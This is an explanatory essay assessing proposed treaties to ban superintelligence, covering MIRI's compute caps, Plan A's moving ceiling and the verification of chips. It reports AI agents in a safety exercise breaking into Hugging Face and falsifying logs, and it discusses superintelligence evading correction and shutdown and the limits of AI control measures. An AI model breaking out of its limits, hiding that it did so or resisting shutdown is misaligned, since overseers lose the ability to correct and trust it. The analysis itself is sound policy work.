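# What a global AI treaty must achieve to be a good outcome

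## The four conditions and the treaties they are meant to judge

Advocates of a global AI treaty mean a binding agreement among states not to build superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists, though several groups have drafted or outlined one. A ban that worked could still leave the world badly off, because people could use the AI that remained legal for mass killing, or the few governments that policed the ban could use their position to dominate everyone else.

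Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, summed up these worries in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. He wrote that a treaty would be a good outcome "only if" it at least reliably prevents superintelligence and grave misuse, and reduces the global concentration of power and wealth. He doesn't define these terms. Grave misuse most naturally means people using AI to cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. Concentration of power is a shift of political, military or economic control to so few people or states that others can no longer check them.

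He adds that many people "understandably argue" that a coin-flip on superintelligence may be better than a treaty that turns into an authoritarian dystopia or shuts humans and other sentient beings out of an astounding future. He doesn't name these people or quite adopt their view. The four conditions don't cover the loss of that future. A treaty could meet all four and still close it off for good if nobody could ever loosen the treaty's rules.

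The post dates from around New Year 2026, since Guerreschi cites a version of his group's Strategic Memo that the Coalition published on 30 December 2025 and announces a visit to Washington for February. He was asking for money and introductions. His group, an Italian nonprofit with ten member organisations and costs of about $7,500 a month, tries to win over about a dozen people who could persuade President Donald Trump to lead a treaty jointly with China. He also asserts that the memo shows how such a treaty would probably prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism. Readers have reason to be wary of this claim because Guerreschi is judging his own design by a test he set, but they can apply the test themselves to any draft, including his.

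### What "only if" commits one to

Taken literally, the sentence lists necessary conditions. A treaty that fails one of them is not a good outcome, however well it does on the other three. A treaty that was certain to stop superintelligence but left the distribution of wealth as it is would therefore fail. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody will find that hard to accept, although such a treaty could still be worth signing. Because of the words "at least", a treaty that meets all four conditions might also turn out badly for some other reason.

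A looser reading treats the conditions as goals to be traded off against each other. Something like this seems unavoidable, because no inspection system catches everything and one has to decide how reliable "reliably" has to be. Suppose one treaty has a 95% chance of preventing superintelligence and gives a small council sweeping powers of search and seizure, while another has an 85% chance and spreads those powers widely. The literal reading gives no way to choose between them, or even to tell whether either passes. Weighting the goals would settle the choice, but people disagree about the weights, and anyone who puts enough weight on one goal can excuse nearly any failure on the rest.

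One can also compare the treaty with what would probably happen without it. The coin-flip remark is a comparison of this kind. The difficulty then lies in forecasting what would happen. Guerreschi describes the present race as leading to catastrophic loss of control, authoritarian capture, or a proper treaty. If the alternatives are that bleak, almost any treaty looks good, which is hard to reconcile with a strict "only if". Someone who expects the race to end in many competing AI systems and broad prosperity would reach the opposite verdict on the same text.

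The literal reading is useful for finding gaps in a draft treaty, because the drafters must address each condition separately. Whether a government should sign a draft with gaps depends on how the draft compares with the baseline.

The choice of verb matters as much. Guerreschi wrote that a treaty "reduces" concentration, but people who restate the test often write "limit". A treaty that froze today's distribution of AI chips, so that no state could add to its share, would limit concentration by stopping the leaders from pulling further ahead. But it wouldn't reduce concentration, and the states with few chips would have promised never to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is somewhat similar. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members to stay without such weapons, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five to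 negotiate disarmament. A treaty could also do the reverse, reducing concentration once by giving poorer states a block of chips, then letting the leaders add chips without limit. The figures below are invented and show the share of the world's AI chips held by two leading states, which starts at 70%.

| Case | Share after one year | Share after ten years | Limits concentration? | Reduces it against today? | Reduces it against the baseline? |
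|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 72% | 90% | No | No | (this is the baseline) |
| Freeze | 70% | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-off transfer, no cap | 60% | 85% | No | Only at first | Yes |

Whether the freeze meets the condition depends on whether the condition says "limits" or "reduces", and on what the freeze is compared with. Limits are easier to write into a treaty because inspectors can check a cap, while a reduction requires somebody to give something up.

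### Superintelligence, chips and binding promises

The case for a ban begins with how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until its output scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model that scores well may still have picked up aims that differ from the intended ones in situations that training never covered. People notice and correct this fault in a weak system. But a system that is better than any person at planning, programming and persuasion could foresee the correction and avoid it. It would have a motive to do so under almost any aim, because it can't achieve anything once switched off. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders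 agree on human control of military SI*. His claim is an intuition, though a notable one because his job is to build advanced AI.

Evidence from existing systems covers only part of the argument. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. So current AI can escape its limits and try to conceal that it has, though in this case people found out. Those who doubt the case for a ban expect developers to get better at catching such behaviour as systems improve, while those who accept it reply that if developers fail to catch a superintelligence even once, they may not get another chance.

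A ban needs something inspectors can count, and most proposals use computing. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and 10,000 chips running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵. A hundred chips would need 27 years to do the same amount. This is why drafts that limit training in FLOP also address how many chips are in one place, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one H100). FLOP are a proxy for capability, since a better training method produces a more capable model from the same number of operations.

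The chips themselves depend on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. A treaty can use this bottleneck, but it is also a concentration of power that predates any treaty, and Washington already uses it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China may buy under licence. He reported few Chinese orders for it, as China tries to build its own chips, and said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the bottleneck will hold for some years, but he has an interest in saying so, and a treaty that relies on it may have less time.

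A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, normally by signing the text and then ratifying it under its own constitution. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Once a state has ratified a treaty, international law obliges it to comply, but no world police force can make it do so. States that never joined have no obligations under the treaty, and arms treaties usually let a party leave after a few months' notice. Companies aren't parties, so each government has to pass laws that bind its own. In practice, a treaty's force depends on verification (the means by which parties check that others comply) and on how the other parties would respond to cheating.

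### The designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned for two decades that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training compute, monitor AI chips and restrict research that could get around the cap.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", published "AI 2040: Plan A". The new paper examines how governments could manage AI development by agreement until 2040.

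The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy relies on several states deterring one another. Deterrence works only as long as each state believes the others would carry out their threats.

Guerreschi and his colleagues want a treaty led by the United States and China and inspired by the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Coalition has worked mostly on the politics of getting such a treaty agreed. Its 356-page Strategic Memo profiles the people who might sway Trump, and pages 124 to 136 cover enforcement mechanisms meant to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarian rule.

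### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has proposed anything like these designs in a negotiation between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. So far there are only political statements, one voluntary arrangement with companies, and a new dialogue between the two countries.

The most concrete step at the United Nations came on 21 September 2026, when Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement of political leaders, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 first signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, want mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution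 that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call is non-binding and specifies no thresholds. Of all the diplomatic texts of 2026, it comes closest to setting out how a treaty would work, but neither the United States nor China, the two states with the most to give up, had signed it at its launch.

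The same week brought more warnings than commitments. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a UN-backed scientific panel described current safeguards as "unravelling", Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the calls but found them too vague. He wants every country to license AI developers and to halt work on AI that improves itself.

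Trump preferred a deal with the companies. On 29 September six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each firm is to review compliance by the January date. These controls could catch a model that enters computer systems in unexpected ways. But none of the milestones limits what a company may build, and companies outside the accord, including every Chinese one, have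 promised nothing.

The United States and China began talks on AI risk in 2023. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that when delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos, which many in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon, alarmed both governments.

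In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is about AI in general, because the Trump administration says "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence". Neither side has announced that a ban on superintelligence is on the agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested later rounds could deal with uncontrollable agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. This would relate to the condition on grave misuse. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue and said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, which Trump refuses to accept.

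The two leaders also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and then decide how serious an incident must be before they notify the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

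Events in November tested that judgement, with ambiguous results. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that on the 10th Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, despite Chinese protests. Trump and Xi met on the 19th. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with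 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents want a human involved in any major military action, but VOA found that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Press accounts of the month focus on the leaders' meeting, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue by the November deadline.

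Nothing in this record concerns who will hold power and wealth under the rules, and some related policy works against spreading them more widely. KJZZ reported that Trump told reporters on his return that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That would keep more of the world's computing in the United States. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will also have tariffs to discuss there, because the trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

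## Preventing superintelligence: what is banned and how long the ban holds

A treaty that only banned building superintelligence would give inspectors almost nothing to check. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may already be superintelligent. A company could also claim, perhaps honestly, that it was aiming for something slightly weaker. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition makes the feared outcome clear, but nothing short of that outcome would prove conclusively that an AI met it.

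Article I of the draft treaty forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Under Article II, if someone develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation, the parties assume that the aim was superintelligence, so a laboratory can't defend an oversized training run by saying that it was trying to build a better chatbot.

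Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they settled for limiting training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Arms control offers precedents for numerical caps. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships they already owned. The analogy is limited because a kiloton is a fixed measure of the explosion itself, while the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model every year.

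### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft lets anyone train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, further training that adapts a finished model, for instance to follow instructions or write software. It applies to models that exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are published, but a state can stop people from greatly improving it, because that takes a lot of computing.

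Developers were already exceeding these limits when MIRI wrote them. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies often keep the figures for their newest models secret, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán (2024) that the compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026, three years after GPT-4 came out, would use about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the cap.

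The draft would therefore do more than freeze AI at its current level. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model at the scale used in 2023. Scher and colleagues set the compute cap below the level at which they expect 2025 algorithms to become dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses. Since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system takes, they prefer to set the cap too low rather than too high, which is sensible if a cap that is too high could kill everyone. Someone who thinks that very unlikely will see a large loss for little benefit.

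Other proposals set a higher limit or didn't specify one. In 2023, campaigners for an AI treaty asked for global limits on training compute and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, called for a pause on training any model more powerful than GPT-4. In compute terms, that limit would be at least ten times higher than MIRI's. It also brings back the problem of prediction, because someone has to judge whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 before it exists.

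The treaty's technical body may authorise training runs above MIRI's cap for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

The draft also requires any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. This threshold fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train in an 8-bit number format and achieve half the chip's top speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in the 16-bit format behind the earlier figures. Under these assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, which a data centre with 100,000 H100s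 would reach in under three hours. Small laboratories can therefore keep their machines unmonitored, and the treaty relies on most people being unwilling to wait two years.

### Why the cap weakens every year

Sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second together. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, which is about 720 days, or two years.

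Better algorithms shorten that time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 81 (3⁴) in four years. The training run that took 720 days then takes about nine and needs only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the threshold where monitoring begins. About two months later it drops below that threshold, and a developer could train a model as capable as the ones the treaty had prohibited without having to report it.

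The draft allows the limits to be lowered in response. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. But the limits can't keep falling indefinitely. For a run to still take two years after four years of progress, the hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to a fifth of an H100. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

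The nine-day run is a little less alarming than it sounds, because it produces a model like those that took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, which MIRI doesn't consider dangerous. Longer secret runs matter more. Two years on the same sixteen chips, with the algorithms of year four, would match about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP under 2025 algorithms, which is more than the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first to pass. With the algorithms of year eight, the same run would match more than 6 × 10²⁷. A state that hid 1,600 chips would have a hundred times as much computing power from the start, equivalent to another four years of algorithmic progress at a threefold yearly gain.

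All of this depends on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, which nobody knows well. Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. They estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. This range means that it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The first row of the table below is a hypothetical case in which a treaty has slowed research enough to reduce that factor to 1.5.

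| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time for the two-year run after four years | Years until the run falls below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (invented) | 143 days | 11.4 |
| 1.8 | 69 days | 7.8 |
| 3 | 9 days | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | 22 hours | 2.8 |

Decay may be slower for a small hidden cluster. Researchers achieved the historical rate while they were free to publish and had more computing for experiments every year, and a treaty would take away both. Some discoveries also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats older designs by more as models grow, so a cheat with sixteen chips would benefit less from such a discovery than the average suggests.

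Other considerations suggest that a cap on training compute could fail sooner. Algorithmic progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. OpenAI's "o-series" models also showed that a model can give better answers by using more compute while answering, which a cap on training doesn't count. Scher and colleagues mention this as an early sign that the technical basis of their plan may be changing. They think the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that delay makes success less likely.

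### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues also propose slowing progress in algorithms by restricting research, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that it is necessary because AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, so a treaty that limits only computing leaves the other route open. Steady progress in algorithms would give the parties some warning before the limits became useless, but a sudden jump might not. They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, today's method of training large networks on large amounts of data, because a treaty based on counting chips would miss a method that needed very few. They have reason to think better methods exist, since people learn from far less data than current models do.

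Article VIII restricts methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. These include ways of spreading training across scattered machines, which could move it out of monitored facilities. The article also covers better AI chips and better ways of making them. A chip that used less electricity for the same work would make a data centre easier to hide. Officials would classify restricted research as "controlled", in which case it continues under observation, or "prohibited". A party may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

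A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict the core work of universities. In the United States, the closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional protection of speech. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear weapons research also began in secret under government control, while AI researchers have published openly for decades and much of what they know is already public. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a ban harder.

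Their other precedents suggest that restrictions can work for a time. The United States controlled encryption as a weapon until 1996. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments, though no billion-dollar companies were waiting for the results. Scher and colleagues also argue that the ban would directly affect few people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Most of them want to obey the law and keep a job, so ending the funding and publication of such work would have a large effect even without harsh penalties. Governments could pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

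Vagueness seems to me a harder objection than precedent can answer.

The draft covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", so an official has to predict what a method will do before anyone has tried it at scale. This is hard. The transformer's inventors, for example, presented it as a way to translate between languages, the kind of specific application that the draft permits and encourages. MIRI proposes a research division that would answer scientists' questions and redraw the boundaries as knowledge changes, much as an American agency now decides which nuclear information is secret. That would settle individual cases, but careful scientists would still avoid research near the boundary, and officials who fear the end of the world will tend to ban more research.

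The draft tries to limit the loss of useful work. It explicitly allows research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities. But many applications are now built on general-purpose models, which would stop improving. The chip provisions would also affect smartphones, because some of the processes for making AI chips also make smartphone chips, and a ban on better fabrication would hold back both. Scher and colleagues note this overlap elsewhere, though they hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI".

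How much of this a treaty needs depends on how long it is meant to last. For four or five years, the parties could rely mainly on a compute cap that they lower from time to time. They couldn't do so for the decades that MIRI has in mind unless algorithmic progress turned out to be very slow. Even a research ban that some people evaded would help. If it cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would be about eleven years, rather than about four, before the prohibited run could escape monitoring.

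### A moving ceiling instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project agrees that the race is too dangerous but wants AI to keep improving under joint control. In its *AI 2040*, which it offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write it, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself.

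Under Plan A, the two governments first bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, they allow companies to train stronger models, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate. Everyone in the world gets access to the results. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. The parties go on to superintelligence only once they are very confident of a solution.

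Nobody would need to trust the expert-level systems during this time. Plan A relies on "control", in which guards and slow network connections keep the systems inside their data centres, other AIs monitor them, and people review anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that these measures would fail against a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling has to stay below that level.

His main argument against a long halt is that the agreement would collapse. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals lasted a few decades before they broke down over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted, by his count, barely two years. If the parties spend fifty years doing nothing and the treaty then fails, they are back where they began. As described above, progress in chips and algorithms would also bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary university hardware. He also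 expects inspectors to miss some chips. By the plan's estimate, a covert project using the missed 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He therefore concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

Past treaties have a more mixed record than Alexander's examples suggest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A research ban would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens a treaty over time, although Alexander thinks stopping that progress entirely could take authoritarian measures. His argument is strongest if the agreement's lifetime is fixed. If it will last ten years either way, those years are worth more with capable AIs working on safety. But a halt and a moving ceiling may not last equally long. A halt offers the parties few rewards for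 staying, while rising capability under a moving ceiling gives each of them more to gain from cheating.

MIRI replies that systems at the level of top experts are already too dangerous to build. Such systems could do AI research, which Scher and colleagues expect could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years, so they want to stop before building them. They also doubt that early systems of this kind would be well-intentioned or controllable, and the plan would yield honest safety research only if the systems were one or the other. Weaker systems might fail to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it would also be better at escaping. Once such a system exists, a treaty has to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), concluded that every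 course it examined carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except building the means to halt AI development and then using them.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers and then push ahead when they should back off. He sees some chance that the plan will produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a full shutdown.

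The moving ceiling also makes any breach more urgent. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that inspectors might need several days to detect a violation. If the violator has millions of expert-level AIs ready to improve one another, it could reach superintelligence by then. Under MIRI's halt, a violator would start with much weaker systems and fewer useful algorithms. A halt is also easier to administer, since regulators need only enforce a fixed rule. Under Plan A, they must repeatedly decide whether the next step is safe, with companies and finance ministries impatient for approval.

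The two designs also differ on secrecy. MIRI would forbid the publication of dangerous research, while Plan A requires companies to make their research public. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that American and Chinese regulators would still ban the most dangerous lines of research, but that anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban. Publication removes much of the reward for racing to a secret breakthrough and lets outsiders challenge regulators who draw the boundaries badly, but it also gives any covert project access to every published advance.

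### Putting a number on "reliably"

Applying Guerreschi's word "reliably" to a draft requires a probability and a period of years. MIRI gives neither for its draft, but the team behind Plan A has made rough estimates. In the comments on Zvi's post, someone speaking for the plan's modelling puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded by then at about 50%.

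If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 45%. The chance of preventing superintelligence is presumably higher, because a covert project at expert level would not yet have built superintelligence, and governments might rescue a failing deal. The figures are guesses by people modelling their own scenario, but they suggest that political collapse threatens the ban more than undetected cheating does, and that few people would call such a ban reliable.

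How long a treaty must last matters as much as its probability of failure. A 50% chance of failure over ten years corresponds to a constant risk of 6.7% a year, and a treaty with that risk has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years. For a 95% chance of lasting thirty years, the risk would have to stay below 0.2% a year. Assuming a constant risk also understates the long-term risk to a compute cap, since better algorithms make cheating easier over time. A treaty that is reliable for five years could therefore have almost no chance of lasting thirty.

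A usable promise would also state its assumptions about algorithms. For example, it might give a 90% chance that nobody builds superintelligence within ten years, provided that the compute needed for a given capability falls by no more than half each year and that nobody finds a method that works on a handful of chips. Inspectors could check the first assumption while the treaty is in force. MIRI's draft lets them test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and if those models improved faster than assumed, the parties would learn that they could count on fewer than ten years. The second assumption is harder to monitor, because inspectors might not detect such a method until somebody used it.

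## Checking compliance: what can be detected and how much surveillance it takes

Nobody can recognise a training run from outside the building, so inspectors have to start with things that are easier to see. They look for the chips first, because even a perfect test of what a chip is computing is useless for a chip nobody has found. Then they check what the chips compute, and watch the people who know how to improve AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists things states could verify now or soon, including the amount of computing, its rough location and its split between training and everyday use.

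### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would have member states' intelligence and police agencies search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, surprise inspections and informers. They reject relying on voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding something. They also reject the cheaper option of tracking only new chips and waiting until these far outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

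Big data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements and permits did not always match satellite images, and it recommends imagery as an independent check. But the images show only a building and its cooling equipment, not the number of chips inside. Someone also has to suspect the building first, which is harder if the owner splits the chips among ten ordinary-looking industrial sites.

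For smaller sites, investigators depend on the paper trail, an approach that American export controls have already tested. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), American rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but enforcement still has gaps.

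The US government was searching without China's help, whereas a treaty would give both governments a right to inspect. That would make ordinary smuggling much harder. It would help less against a government that wanted to cheat, because it would do the hiding itself, perhaps on military bases.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors can count chips as they leave the factory and check that the numbers add up at each later stop, as they do with uranium in civilian nuclear plants. If the numbers don't add up, inspectors know how many chips are missing but not where they went. Some will have failed, so owners would have to hand in dead chips to account for them. Part of this system already exists. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to critics of Plan A, Scott Alexander points out that since January 2026 the US government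 has made chipmakers identify their customers and their customers' customers, and certify how well those buyers guard the chips. The rules came with the government's decision to allow some chip sales to China.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. This only works if the owner cooperates because, as Scher and colleagues note about remote checks in general, an owner could decline to install the necessary software.

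The parties would then move every connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites. A cheat could scatter chips in smaller groups, but 100,000 of them would need 6,250 hiding places, and chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful training run across scattered sites at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. This is reassuring for Plan A, which is concerned with models stronger than today's, but less so for MIRI's draft, which caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the largest runs now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a run at 0.1% of that scale would reach the cap.

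### How long a hidden project would need

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators would trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. Nobody has carried out such a search, so the figure is a judgement. The plan's modellers also give an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China would obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides did their jobs competently. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) admits that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

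In the plan's scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even 1.5% is three million. Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, while the modellers' range is a share of the world's. If China owned a tenth of the world total (an invented figure) and hid 1.5 million, which was the modellers' median before allowing for detection, the United States would have located only 92.5% of China's chips.

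Plan A claims that a project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage because it would have so little computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal companies use about 100 million for AI research.

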